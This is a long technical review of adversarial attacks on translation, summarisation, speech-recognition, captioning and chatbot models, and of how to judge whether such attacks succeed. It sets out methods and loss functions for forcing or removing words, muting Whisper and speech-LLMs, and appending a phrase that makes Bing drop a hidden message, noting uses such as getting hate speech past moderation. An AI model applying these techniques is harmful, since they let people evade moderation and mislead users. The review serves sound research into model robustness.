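| French | 1.9 | 7.7 | 2,300 | 8,900 |
| German | 1.9 | 6.5 | 1,900 | 7,800 |
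| Czech | 1.5 | 5.3 | 1,200 | 6,100 |

The edit counts are averages over attacks that removed the word, regardless of what happened to the rest of the translation. The query counts also include failed attempts. They look like totals for a whole test set of about 1,100 sentences, since dividing by 1,100 gives one or two queries per sentence with gradients and five to eight without, close to the number of edits. Attacks with and without gradients took about the same time, because computing and sorting gradients is extra work.

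The random attacker is a weak baseline because, unlike DeepWordBug and other black-box attacks on classifiers, it doesn't use the translation model's outputs to choose its next edit. A black-box attacker that first looked for the important words would probably need fewer edits, so the table is better evidence that choosing edits deliberately helps than that an attacker needs access to the model's weights.

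Push attacks failed much more often than mute attacks, and success rates depended on α. Ebrahimi and colleagues mostly tried to replace a word with the translator's second choice for that position. When they tried the hundredth choice instead, the success rate was less than a tenth as high.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues' attack showed no such drop, but it only had to make the target word appear somewhere in the translation, and it could replace source words with other real words that might lead the model to output the target. An attacker who can only misspell words and must preserve the rest of the translation has far fewer ways to produce an unlikely word.

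### Attacking a copy of Google Translate

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, trained copies of commercial translators to use as surrogates. They sent about 4.5 million English sentences to Google, Bing and Systran's translation services, collected the German translations, and trained a transformer on each service's output.

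The copies translated almost as well as the originals, with BLEU scores at most 0.6 points lower on news and 0.9 lower on TED talks. They also produced similar sentences, with a BLEU score of 65.6 to 69.0 between a copy's translations and those of its original. For comparison, two models the researchers trained on identical data in another experiment scored 62.1 against each other. Collecting the data through the official interfaces would have cost about $12,800 at Google or $6,000 at Bing, but the researchers estimate that an attacker could scrape it from a public web page for about $10 of computing time.

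The search for altered texts is much like the search for universal triggers, and tests the 50 most promising replacement tokens for each position in the input.

A targeted flip is a form of push attack in which the loss is low when a chosen wrong word is likely at the original word's position. One such flip worked on Google, producing "22°C" in place of "102°F". On Systran, a small change to a sentence about Hong Kong joining China turned "grau" (grey) into "froh" (happy). In a systematic test, Wallace and colleagues tried to turn one word into its opposite in each of 200 translated news sentences. They barred the attack from adding the opposite or its synonyms to the English input, but other edits can still make the new word a correct translation.

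Another attack works in reverse, changing the input as much as possible while keeping the output the same. The attacker starts with a sentence such as "I will kill you", replaces its tokens one by one, and stops just before the translation changes. The result is nonsense that still gets the original sentence's translation. For instance, Google translated a garbled line containing "tobobombier the Laaand" as a German sentence meaning "I will bomb the country". The researchers measured the attack on the same 200 news sentences instead of threats.

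| | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips: success on the copy | 87.5% | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Flips: share of these that transferred | 22.0% | 12.0% | 23.0% |
| Flips: share of input tokens changed | 10.1% | 10.7% | 13.3% |
| Nonsense: success on the copy | 88.0% | 90.5% | 91.0% |
| Nonsense: share of these that transferred | 17.5% | 14.5% | 11.0% |
| Nonsense: share of input tokens changed | 34.3% | 29.2% | 37.4% |

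The transfer rates count only attacks that had already worked on the copy. Out of all 200 sentences, flips worked on about 19% for Google, 10% for Bing and 18% for Systran. An attacker who can try many sentences, or many versions of one sentence, may not mind such low rates. Someone who needs one particular word reversed in one particular sentence would usually fail. Unlike Ebrahimi and colleagues' ratio, the scores don't account for changes to the rest of the translation.

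When Wallace and colleagues built attacks on an ordinary translation model trained on a public dataset, only 8.8% also worked on Google's translator. Training the model on Google's own translations instead roughly doubled that rate.

These attacks worked in April 2020, before Google moved its service to Gemini models, so its rates in particular are out of date.

### Making the translator drop everything that follows

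Wallace and colleagues also removed whole passages from translations. They searched for a phrase that an attacker could add after any text to make the translation system leave out both the phrase and whatever came after it. The search starts with seven random tokens and changes them to bring the translation as close as possible to the translation without them, on average over a batch of texts. The phrase it found for Bing begins with "kostenfrei übrigens categories" and ends in fragments of words.

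In one example, the English text reported a rise in Apple's share price, followed by the phrase and then "the revolution begins at 6pm". Bing's German translation contained only the news about Apple. The researchers paired each of ten ordinary openings with each of ten secret messages and checked the 100 translations by hand. In 76 of them, Bing dropped the phrase and the message or put only punctuation in their place. Because the texts reuse the same openings and messages, they are less varied than 100 separately written texts would be.

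In an untargeted attack, the same team found a phrase with the opposite effect. Adding the German word "Siehe" (see) seven times made Systran's translations almost unrelated to the original ones, with a BLEU score of 5.5 between them. Adding seven random tokens left the score at about 60.

### Silencing a speech recogniser

Bing's translations ended too early. An attacker can go further and make a model stop before it writes anything. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) did this to Whisper, OpenAI's family of speech recognisers, by playing a short sound before the speech. The sound makes Whisper's end symbol the most likely first token.

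The attacker only has to control one token in one position, which makes the loss very simple:

loss = −(sum over recordings of log P(first token is the end symbol))

The sound lasts 0.64 seconds and consists of 10,240 numbers, which the attacker adjusts by gradient descent on about five hours of recorded speech. The attacker limits the size of these numbers to keep the sound quieter than normal speech, and Raina and colleagues expect it to resemble static. The resulting sound also works on recordings that were not used to find it.

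Each of eight Whisper models needed its own sound. The sounds silenced the models on 97.8% to 99.7% of new recordings from the same collection of audiobooks, and on 92.4% to 100% of recordings from talks, television and volunteers reading aloud. Random sounds of the same length had no effect. The attack failed mostly on long recordings. For the medium-sized model, the recordings where it failed normally gave transcripts of 43 words, compared with 17 where it succeeded. Even where it failed, the attack shortened the transcripts to 25 words.

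The same sounds were less reliable when Whisper translated foreign speech into English. The smallest model still produced nothing for 94% to 99.9% of recordings, depending on the language, but the medium-sized one did so for only 10.5% to 50.7%.

A sound made for one model never worked on a model of another size. Raina and colleagues explain that all the models must recognise the sound of a word like "zoo", but the end symbol has no sound, so each model responds to a different sound. Training a sound on three or four models at once silenced two of them and did not affect the others. An attacker therefore needs the weights of the exact model, but anyone can download Whisper's. The researchers point out that people could use the attack to get hate speech past automatic moderation, or to stop eavesdroppers from transcribing private calls.

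Later speech models connect a speech encoder to a large language model and follow written instructions. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested the attack on two of these models, Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech, using sounds of different lengths. The figures below show the share of recordings for which each model produced no text.

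| Length of sound | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Qwen2-Audio, beam | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 seconds | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1.6 seconds | 95.5% | 95.8% | 74.0% | 17.3% |
| 3.2 seconds | 100.0% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 46.0% |
| 6.4 seconds | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 81.1% |

A sound long enough to silence Whisper had almost no effect on Qwen2-Audio, but one five times as long silenced it completely. Granite-Speech shows how much the decoding method can matter. Ma and colleagues explain that its default beam search favours longer outputs, and an empty transcript is the shortest possible.

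The 3.2-second sound for Qwen2-Audio also worked with instructions that the researchers hadn't used when optimising it. They had optimised it while asking for a transcript, but it still silenced the model on 99.7% of recordings when they asked for a French translation.

They then made sounds meant to silence the model only for certain speakers. One sound, aimed at women, left the transcript empty for 92.2% of women's recordings and 14.7% of men's. Targeting men was harder, and only 71.2% of their recordings came out empty. Targeting by language was more precise. A sound meant to block English and allow French silenced 85.4% of English recordings and no French ones, and another silenced 92.6% of Chinese recordings and no English ones. Someone who tested such a system with a voice or language that the sound didn't target might notice nothing unusual. As with Whisper, the attacker needs the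 model's weights to find the sound.

### Removing one object from a caption

*Attacking Image Captioning Towards Accuracy-Preserving Target Words Removal* (Ji et al., 2020) aims, like the mute attack, to remove chosen words while keeping the rest of the output correct, in this case an image caption. Ji and colleagues trained a network to generate the change to the image, with one part of the loss for removing the words and another for keeping the caption accurate. On two captioners, the attack removed 93.8% and 91.9% of the target words, while the captions stayed 97.3% and 97.4% accurate.

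Swapping a word in a caption has received less attention in these works. As a proof of concept, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) changes the colours in a photograph to swap a word in its caption, and it describes changing exactly one word as harder than attacking a classifier.

Fooling the image classifier inside a captioner works no better for hiding words than for inserting them. Zhang and colleagues' patches against the classifier removed words such as "person" and "man" from only about 11% of captions. Their printed patch against the whole captioner, which volunteers wore on their jackets, hid the keyword in 92.4% of cases.

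Daw, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Hiding-in-Plain-Sight (HiPS) Attack on CLIP for Targetted Object Removal from Images*, also left the caption-writing part of the model out of the search, but they used CLIP rather than trying to make a classifier give a wrong label. Their attack alters a photograph with two main objects so that CLIP matches it less closely with one object's name and more closely with the other's. They then gave the altered photograph to CLIP-Cap, a captioner that uses CLIP's image encoder.

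| What the attack changes | Target removed | Other object kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only lowers the target's match | 90% | 78% | 72% |
| Only raises the other object's match | 76% | 100% | 76% |
| Both | 94% | 100% | 94% |

Strengthening one object removed the other from three quarters of the captions, even though that version of the loss did not include the target. The test used only 50 hand-picked photographs. Daw and colleagues also note that their scores don't account for bad grammar or for objects that appear in the caption but not in the picture.

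*Do Not Leave a Gap* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2026) is mainly about the objects that models invent when an attack hides a real one. It attacks three open vision-language models: LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. Earlier attacks hide an object by suppressing the features of the region it occupies. Guesmi and Shafique say this leaves a gap that the language model fills with a guess. In one of their examples, such an attack hid a person in a park, but the new caption mentioned a fire hydrant that wasn't there and described the scene as an abstract painting.

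Their own attack makes the object's region resemble the background instead. The attacker marks the object with a box and then changes the pixels to minimise a sum of four terms:

1. the difference between the average and spread of the features inside the box and those outside it
2. the distance between each feature inside the box and a weighted average of background features
3. any change to the background features
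4. the roughness of the altered pixels inside the box

The table shows the range of results across the three models and two photo collections. VIP is the main earlier attack that suppresses features, and masking covers the object.

| Method | Target no longer named | Objects in the original caption still named |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 100% | 37–55% |
| VIP | 80–98% | 42–62% |
| Guesmi and Shafique's attack | 89–98% | 77–86% |

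The last column probably understates how well the new attack preserves the rest of the caption, because the published formula counts the hidden object among the original objects. If a caption named five objects, even a perfect attack would score at most 80%.

The first column uses a looser criterion. An attack counts as a success whenever the object's name is gone, even if a synonym or a different object has replaced it. In an underwater scene, the model described the hidden object as a sea urchin. Guesmi and Shafique acknowledge that this is a substitution, though one that fits the surrounding coral reef. Similarly, in the German translation, the model replaced "Augustine" with something plausible.

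Guesmi and Shafique also report that their attack produces far fewer invented objects, which make up 14% to 23% of the objects named, compared with 41% to 58% for VIP. These figures need some caution because, in 23 of the 24 results for the attacks the paper compares, the share of invented objects and the share of original objects still named add up to exactly 100%. The two shares have different denominators, so this should rarely happen, and one may have been calculated from the other.

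The attack requires full access to the model and allows large changes to each pixel. The limit is 0.2, or 51 brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do. M-Attack used a limit of 16 steps against commercial models. Most pixels in this attack probably changed by much less than the limit, because the altered images scored 0.94 to 0.96 on a standard measure of similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical.

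## When the forced word is a correct translation of the altered text

Researchers usually count a forced-word attack as successful whenever the output contains the chosen word, even if that word correctly translates something the attacker wrote into the source.

Cheng and colleagues print three summaries into which Seq2Sick forced the words "police arrest". These are the parts of each text that matter.

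| Original text | Altered text | New summary |
|---|---|---|
| "north korea is entering its fourth winter" | "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter" | "north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages" |
| "congolese rebels said sunday" | "nordic detectives said sunday" | "nordic police arrest" a number "in congo" |
| "nursing a respiratory infection" | "cops cops respiratory infection" | "yeltsin stays home after police arrest" |

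In the North Korean example, both keywords have a near-synonym in the altered text, and the summary is about as faithful to that text as possible. In the other two examples, "police" comes from "detectives" or "cops", but nothing in the altered text describes an arrest. Four of the six forced words are therefore fair summaries of the attacker's text, and the model added the other two without support from the text.

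A translation example has the same problem. The keywords were "Hund sitzt" (dog sits), and the source described two men in swim trunks jumping in the air at a beach. Seq2Sick changed "swim trunks jump" to "dog Leon comes". "Hund" is the correct German for "dog", so only "sitzt" could be a mistake. Even that is hard to judge, because it is hard to say what a correct translation of "wearing dog Leon comes in the air" would be.

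Cheng and colleagues note that their attack doesn't simply copy the keyword into the source. They observe that the changed words and the keywords occur together in the training data, and suggest that the model has learned the connection but fails to select what to focus on. However, "detectives" and "police" occur together largely because they mean nearly the same thing, and a good summariser should have learned that.

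Changing every word of a summary is also weak evidence of an error, because a text can have several good summaries. One news item reported that Slobodan Milosevic had ordered most of his army units back to barracks and might avoid a NATO attack. Replacing "ordered" with "jean-sebastien" changed the summary from "milosevic orders army back to barracks" to "nato may not attack kosovo". The attack counted as a success, although the new summary roughly matches another point in the text.

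### Sentiment and perplexity as evidence of meaning

Cheng and colleagues used an online sentiment classifier to test whether their altered texts kept their meaning. The classifier gave a different result after the attack for 11 of 500 sentences from DUC2003 (2.2%). But sentiment is far too coarse for this test, because turning Congolese rebels into Nordic detectives changes who did what and may leave the sentiment unchanged.

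They also measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probabilities to the words of a text. A perplexity of 100 means that the model's uncertainty about each word was, on average, equal to that of a choice among 100 equally likely words.

| Texts | DUC2003 | DUC2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 102 | 121 |
| Altered to change every word of the summary | 114 | 149 |
| Altered to force one keyword | 160 | 199 |
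| Altered to force two keywords | 352 | 385 |

They conclude that the altered texts keep their syntactic structure. This is plausible for the second row, but forcing two keywords more than tripled the perplexity. Even the rise for one keyword is large. Perplexity is an average over the whole text, and the attack changed only about 2 words in 35, so those two words must have fitted very badly. They report no perplexity for three keywords, which required about nine changes.

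### Weighing the damage against the change

Michel, Li and colleagues raised the objection a year after *Seq2Sick*, in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019). They proposed that an attack on a translator should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the output. Without the first condition, they note, "he's very friendly" would count as a valid alteration of "he's very adversarial". *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) raises the same objection to an earlier attack, in which the altered sentence produced a very different output although the translator had not malfunctioned.

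Michel and colleagues turn the idea into a formula. Let s be the similarity between the original and altered sources, from 0 to 1. The damage d is the share of its quality that the translation loses, measured by its similarity to a human reference translation:

d = (similarity before the attack − similarity after it) ÷ similarity before

If the translation gets no worse, d is 0. The attack succeeds if

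s + d > 1, or equivalently d > 1 − s

so the output must lose more than the source did. In one of their French examples, three misspelled words left s at 0.81 and cost the translation 84% of its score. The sum is 1.65, a clear success.

To choose a similarity measure, the researchers asked people to rate pairs of sentences from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (same meaning and well formed). The best match was chrF, which compares runs of characters instead of whole words. Its correlation with the ratings of French source sentences was 0.59, compared with 0.42 for BLEU.

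They then attacked several translation models by replacing three words per sentence under different restrictions. These are the averages for one French-to-English model that works on whole words.

| Permitted replacement | s | d | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| One of the ten nearest words by embedding | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| The same word with letters swapped | 0.87 | 0.24 | 1.10 |

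Only the letter swaps averaged above 1 on every model and language. The middle row suggests that Seq2Sick's reliance on nearby embeddings may not preserve meaning, although these attacks were untargeted.

A score for a whole sentence can easily fail to reflect an error in a single word. Michel and colleagues list "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", a misspelling of "it was in July 1969", as a failed attack with s = 0.54 and d = 0. But a French reader would easily understand the altered sentence, and the month is missing from the translation. For keyword attacks, they suggest adjusting the scores to account for the keyword in the output and its translation in the source. That would penalise an attack that puts "dog" in the source to get "Hund" in the output, but they didn't test it.

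Another approach compares the output with the altered source. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) translates the altered source and then translates the result back. If the attack inserts "dog" and the model outputs "Hund", the back-translation recovers "dog", so the attack doesn't count. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*, point out that when something is lost, the model that translates back may be responsible. They therefore start a second round trip from the output and accept the attack only if little is lost in that second trip.

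The thresholds make their test unsuitable for a single forced word. For English to German, an error counts only if the BLEU score of the first round trip is less than half that of the original text's round trip. Suppose a translator turned the policeman who helps protesters into one who arrests them, and everything else survived both translations. The BLEU score would fall from 1 to about 0.75, so this serious error wouldn't count.

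### How many successes survive a dictionary check

Wu and colleagues measured how often the objection applies. They attacked an English-to-Chinese transformer on 1,418 news sentences and checked the successful attacks with a bilingual dictionary. They counted a success at forcing a word as invalid if the altered source had gained one of that word's English translations. A success at removing a word was invalid if the source had lost the corresponding English word.

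The published success rate is a share of all the texts attacked, while the invalid rate is a share of the successes. If the invalid rate were a share of all texts, targeted flips would have more invalid successes (68%) than successes (46%), which is impossible. The last column of this table therefore multiplies the success rate by the share of successes that were valid.

| Goal | Attack | Success | Invalid, of these | Valid success |
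|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force a word | Seq2Sick | 59.2% | 44.2% | 33.0% |
| Force a word | TextFooler with gradients | 0.9% | 25.0% | 0.6% |
| Remove a word | Targeted flips | 45.6% | 67.7% | 14.7% |
| Remove a word | TextFooler with gradients | 84.6% | 60.8% | 33.1% |
| Remove a word | Random replacement | 53.9% | 64.1% | 19.4% |

Random replacement changes 30% of the source tokens without regard to the translator, yet it "removed" the chosen word more often than targeted flips did. Replacing enough of a sentence often deletes the English word that the chosen word translates, so the translation disappears too.

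The corrected rates are still rough. A dictionary check misses that "detectives" justifies "police" unless the dictionary lists one as a translation of the other, so 33% is probably too high for Seq2Sick. For removed words, the corrected rate can be too low, because an exact lookup treats a word that was only misspelled as deleted, although a reader may still recognise it.

Wallace and colleagues banned the new word and its synonyms, but targeted flips can still delete the source text that produced the old word. The 68% reported by Wu and colleagues measures that deletion.

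### A stricter rule for removing words

Wu and colleagues then changed the task so that a success is much more likely to be a real error. The attacker starts from a word in the source, such as "working", and tries to make its translation disappear. Three conditions apply:

1. The attacker may edit any word except the chosen one.
2. None of the chosen word's dictionary translations may appear in the output.
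3. The altered source must be a fluent and meaningful sentence.

The second condition is necessary because edits elsewhere can change what a word means. Chinese uses different words for "working" at a job and "working" meaning functioning, and either may be correct once the context has changed. The third matters because a word among jumbled words may no longer have a definite meaning, and a translator could reasonably leave it out. Some false successes probably still pass the rule, since a translator can also use a good synonym that the dictionary lacks.

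For this task they built TWGA (Targeted Word Gradient adversarial Attack), which adapts Guo and colleagues' search over token probabilities but leaves the chosen word fixed. At each step of the translation, it adds up a margin loss over the tokens h of all the word's dictionary translations:

max(logit of h − best logit outside the translations + μ, 0)

A term reaches zero once h's score is μ below the highest score among the other tokens. Two language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, add penalties for text that reads badly.

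Wu and colleagues tested only words that the translator had originally got right. These are the success rates under the new rule, before any check of whether people find the sentences meaningful.

| Attack | LSTM | Transformer | Transformer, larger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 14.9% | 10.6% | 8.2% |
| Targeted flips | 33.9% | 34.5% | not tested |
| TextFooler with gradients | 45.1% | 32.8% | not tested |
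| Seq2Sick, with its loss reversed | 57.7% | 47.2% | 42.4% |
| TWGA | 82.8% | 72.9% | 57.9% |

Random replacement's success rate fell from 53.9% to 10.6% on the transformer. The two tests used different sets of chosen words, but a drop this large suggests the new rule removes most of the empty successes. TWGA changed about 12% of the source, or roughly four tokens in a 36-token sentence. Its success rate was lower on the larger test of 53,834 chosen words, perhaps partly because the sentences were shorter and left fewer other words to edit.

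The third condition is the weak point. Wu and colleagues took 100 sentences on which all four attacks other than random replacement had succeeded, and had people rate the altered versions. The raters judged 34% of TWGA's versions meaningful, 60% mediocre and 6% meaningless, compared with 21%, 63% and 16% for Seq2Sick. They stress that 94% of TWGA's sentences were not meaningless, but their own rule requires meaningful ones.

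If the same shares held for all of TWGA's successes on the transformer, its 73% success rate would fall to about 69% without the meaningless sentences, and to 25% with only the meaningful ones. The sample isn't random, and Wu and colleagues give no ratings for the original sentences, some of which might also have seemed mediocre. Still, the true success rate depends heavily on how meaningful a sentence must be to count.

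Making the translator omit a whole sentence avoids some of these difficulties. In *NMT-Obfuscator Attack*, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) insert one word between an ordinary sentence and a second one, such as "I planted the bomb", so that the translator leaves out the second. Both original sentences stay unchanged, so the omission is a real error as long as the whole text still makes sense.

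The attack finds the word by taking a gradient step on its embedding, collecting the 20 nearest real tokens, and picking the one that GPT-2 scores as most natural in context. In one example against the commercial translator DeepL, the inserted word was "this". The attack succeeded in more than half of cases, about as often as Wallace and colleagues' suffix dropper, with much lower perplexity.

They count an attack as successful when the new translation is within five token edits of the original translation. A full translation of their shortest target, "it's all fake", might fit within that limit, but this was probably rare, given the near-perfect BLEU scores.

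### Forced words have no equivalent rule

Wu and colleagues' rule works only for attacks that remove a word from the translation. The attacker leaves the source of that word in place, which is usually enough to show that the translation should include it. Showing that a forced word does not belong is harder, because one has to rule out everything in the altered source that could justify it, including synonyms, paraphrases and implications.

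Wallace and colleagues' ban on the new word and its synonyms partly achieves this. In the "police arrest" examples, it would probably exclude "apprehended" but might allow "detectives", since a detective is a kind of police officer and the words are not strict synonyms. A longer list of banned words would exclude more false successes, but it would also exclude harmless edits and could never cover every way of expressing an idea.

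Sadrizadeh and colleagues describe no ban of this kind in their 2023 keyword attack. They report that the altered sources stay similar to the originals, but their sentences averaged 27 words, and a sentence that long can remain similar overall after "war" replaces one of its words. The 99.3% success rate for "guerre" could therefore include many correct translations. The only example they print is for "programme", so it doesn't show how many.

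The most reliable check would be to show the altered source and the output to people who read both languages. Attacks on text classifiers are easier to check because people only have to read each text and name its class, as 23 students did for Liang and colleagues. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Sadrizadeh and colleagues report a bilingual check of their forced words.

### When the attack misspells the targeted word

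Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only edits that produce words outside the model's vocabulary. This guards against the easiest kind of false success, a correct translation of a different real word. The safeguard is incomplete because German has many compounds and inflected forms, and an edit could produce one that the vocabulary lacks.

The safeguard works fairly well for push attacks. When "Wettbewerb" (competition) is garbled into "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", nothing in the result means "throwaway", so "throwaway" is an error whatever the correct translation might be.

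A mute attack, which removes a word from the translation, produces a convincing error only if people can still read the original word through the misspelling. The same garbled string no longer means "competition" to any reader, so a translation without "competition" would be reasonable. "Afuiguste" might still pass for "Auguste", and a patient German reader could probably recover "Psychotherapeut" from "Psy6hothearpeiut". But Ebrahimi and colleagues didn't test this with readers, and they left to future work the question of which edits harm intelligibility least.

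Wu and colleagues' rule would forbid all of these edits because each one alters the targeted word. That is stricter than necessary for a light misspelling. Michel and colleagues' letter swaps are a reasonable compromise. They exchange two neighbouring letters inside a word where possible, and earlier reading research found that this does little harm to human readers. Michel and colleagues also require the result to be outside the model's vocabulary, such as "Puorquoi" for "Pourquoi".

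### What fluency scores miss

Recent work still relies heavily on automatic checks. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on models for Bangla, accepts an altered text if its sentence embedding is similar enough to the original's. The paper acknowledges that this measure can overestimate similarity for very short texts and that human annotators had not yet confirmed the results.

*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, presented at the translation conference EAMT in 2026, allows alterations to change the source text's meaning, so it avoids the problem of preserving it. People and automatic measures that need no reference translation evaluate each translation against the altered source. In one example, "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today".

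The altered text still has to be good English, and the paper tests two ways to ensure this. The direct version swaps only whole words from a list of about 10,000, adds a penalty from a classifier trained to recognise grammatical sentences, and then picks the candidate with the lowest perplexity under the language model Qwen 2.5. The two-phase version first allows pieces of words, which often produces nonsense, and then makes further replacements to lower the perplexity. Thirteen annotators rated the English texts from 1 to 5.

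| Text | Perplexity | Grammaticality | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Direct version | 224.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Two-phase version | 68.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

The two-phase texts were as natural as the originals when measured by perplexity. People rated them far lower than the originals, and no better than the direct version's texts, whose perplexity was more than three times as high. An attack that minimises a language model's score can evidently find sentences that score well but read badly. TWGA and the sentence-hiding attack also use language models to keep their texts natural, so their fluency scores can't replace human ratings.

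This matters for removed words, as one of the paper's examples of mistranslation shows. The altered text describes a pump as "covered by a lifetime manufacturer joist", and the Czech translation leaves out "joist". This meets Wu and colleagues' first two conditions, that the word is intact in the source and missing from the output. But a joist is a floor beam, which makes no sense here, so a human translator might well have left the word out too.

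## Which outputs can be forced at all

Cheng and colleagues conclude from their experiments that seq2seq models are inherently more robust than image classifiers. They argue that because text is discrete, an attacker can't make tiny changes, and readers can easily notice larger ones. They also argue that the number of possible outputs is almost unlimited, so if each sentence counts as a class, each class takes up almost none of the space the attacker has to search.

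Seq2Sick states that seq2seq models can't produce some sentences at all, but it tested only attacks that force keywords or non-overlapping outputs, never a whole chosen sentence. It also took the success rate for image classifiers from Carlini and Wagner instead of measuring it.

### Four combinations of input and output

Results from the earlier sections fill most of the comparison that the claim needs.

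| Input and output | Target | Success | What the attacker changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image to class | a chosen label | 100% | pixels |
| Image to sentence | an exact caption | 95.8% | pixels, typically by half a brightness step |
| Text to class | the highest or lowest star rating | 99.0% | one added sentence |
| Text to sentence | one keyword in a summary | 99.8% | about 2 words in 30 |
| Text to sentence | three keywords in a summary | 43.0% | about 9 words in 30 |

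Attacks on image models succeeded only about four percentage points less often when the target was a whole sentence rather than a label. Attacks on text summarizers failed for most summaries when they tried to force just three words into the output. Whether the input is discrete therefore seems to matter more than how many outputs are possible.

The number of possible outputs matters less than Cheng and colleagues suggest, partly because the attacker's loss has a separate term for each word. Forcing a ten-word caption from a vocabulary of 10,000 is more like solving ten linked problems with 10,000 classes each than one problem with 10⁴⁰ classes.

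The comparison has weaknesses, though. The captioner itself generated the target captions, so some image was certain to produce each of them, but no text was guaranteed to make Cheng and colleagues' summariser use three random keywords together. The models and tasks also differ, and Xu and colleagues forced exact captions from Show-and-Tell only 44.0% of the time when they used a single weight for all images.

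### Why the hundredth likeliest word was hard in one study and easy in another

Ebrahimi and colleagues succeeded less than a tenth as often when the target was the translator's hundredth choice of word as when it was the second choice. In Sadrizadeh and colleagues' attacks on English-to-French translation, the success rate rose from 76.1% to 85.5%.

The attack method can't explain most of this difference. Sadrizadeh and colleagues also ran Seq2Sick on the same task, and its success rate fell only from 69.3% to 61.9%. Neither attack came close to a tenfold drop on this task, which suggests that the difference comes from the task itself.

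One difference is that Ebrahimi and colleagues fixed the position of the word, while Sadrizadeh and colleagues let the attack choose it. Suppose the hundredth candidate trails the top word by 9, 4 and 12 logits at three positions. An attacker who has to use the first position must close a gap of 9, while one who can choose can use the second, where the gap is 4. Sadrizadeh and colleagues tested the effect of fixing the position only for the second most likely word, so their results don't show how much of the tenfold drop comes from the position.

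The permitted edits also differ. Replacing a whole token can sometimes put a translation of the target into the source, which a misspelling can't easily do.

Only Ebrahimi and colleagues required the rest of the translation to stay intact. In Sadrizadeh and colleagues' attacks, less likely targets degraded the translation more. Successful attacks lowered the French translations' BLEU scores by 17% when the target was the model's second choice and by 23% when it was the hundredth. Some of those attacks might fail under the stricter rule.

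Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, and the two studies used different translators. But a word's rank is a poor guide to how hard that word is to force unless the attacker's freedom is also known.

### Exact replies from a chatbot

He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, come closest to separating the effects of discrete input and the target. They trained a chatbot on technical-support conversations about the operating system Ubuntu and tried to make it produce exact sentences under greedy decoding. They used two lists of target sentences, one with 500 replies that the model had given to test messages and one with 1,000 malicious replies, such as "i command you", which they built from 200 handwritten ones. The input could be up to 15 words long and didn't have to resemble an existing message.

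| Input | Model's own replies | Malicious replies |
|---|---|---|
| Any vectors in place of word embeddings | 95% | 7.2% |
| Vectors pushed towards real words | 63.4% | 1.7% |
| The same vectors, then replaced by real words | 0% | 0% |
| Real words throughout the search | 82.8% | 0% |

The result in the third row matches what Cheng and colleagues saw when they switched to real words at the end. In their own experiments, Glass and He found that the switch changed each vector only a little, but the differences built up as the encoder read the text.

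The successful search uses only real words at every step. It takes one position at a time, uses the gradient to pick the 100 most promising words, tries each of them, and keeps the best. It goes through the whole input up to 50 times, and repeats the process from ten random starting inputs.

The first and last rows show that restricting the attacker to real words lowered success by about 12 percentage points when the targets were the model's own replies. Switching to malicious replies lowered it by almost 88 points, even when the attacker could use any vectors. In this experiment, the choice of target mattered far more than whether the input was discrete. Chen and colleagues' exact captions correspond to the easy column, so their 95.8% is weak evidence about sentences the captioner wouldn't normally write.

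The first column also shows how good the search is. Each of those replies has a known input that produces it, the original test message, so a perfect search would score 100%. This one missed about one in six. Finding nothing for 1,000 malicious replies is therefore good evidence, though not proof, that very few have a suitable input.

A chatbot trained on telephone conversations gave none of the malicious replies on the list either. Two trained on film subtitles, which contain many such lines, gave 3% and 6.6% of the listed replies. He and Glass also tried to make each chatbot output 500 random sequences of common words, and never succeeded. They suggest that the decoder, which works much like a language model, prevents ungrammatical output.

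To find out whether any input produces a given output, researchers built a toy model small enough to test exhaustively. It reads up to six characters and writes the next word letter by letter. With 33 characters, there are about 1.3 billion inputs of length six. Of the 10,000 ordinary words in the training data, one version of the model produced 22.3% and another 9.1%. Neither produced any of 500 malicious strings or 18,000 random ones. If the enumeration was complete, no input to either version produces those strings or most of the ordinary words.

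He and Glass report that one model produced 6.5 million non-words, such as "consultanc", and that these made up 50.72% of its outputs. That implies about 13 million inputs, or 1% of all possible inputs. Either one of the figures is wrong or the search covered only a small part of the input space.

### A likely reply and a possible one

Chatbots often sample their words instead of always choosing the most likely one, so He and Glass also tried a looser test. A target reply passed if the model assigned its words an average log-probability at least as high as that of words in real replies. For one Ubuntu model, 57.7% of the malicious replies passed, and 49.2% passed when the input also had to read naturally.

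These rates are less alarming than they sound. The model's perplexity on real replies was about 51, so a target can pass with a typical probability of 2% per word. At that probability, a four-word reply plus the end symbol would appear about once in 340 million samples. Any particular human reply is also unlikely, which is why malicious replies can match its probability. Under a stricter test, which requires every word to reach the threshold, the rate was 16.7%, or 10.2% with natural input.

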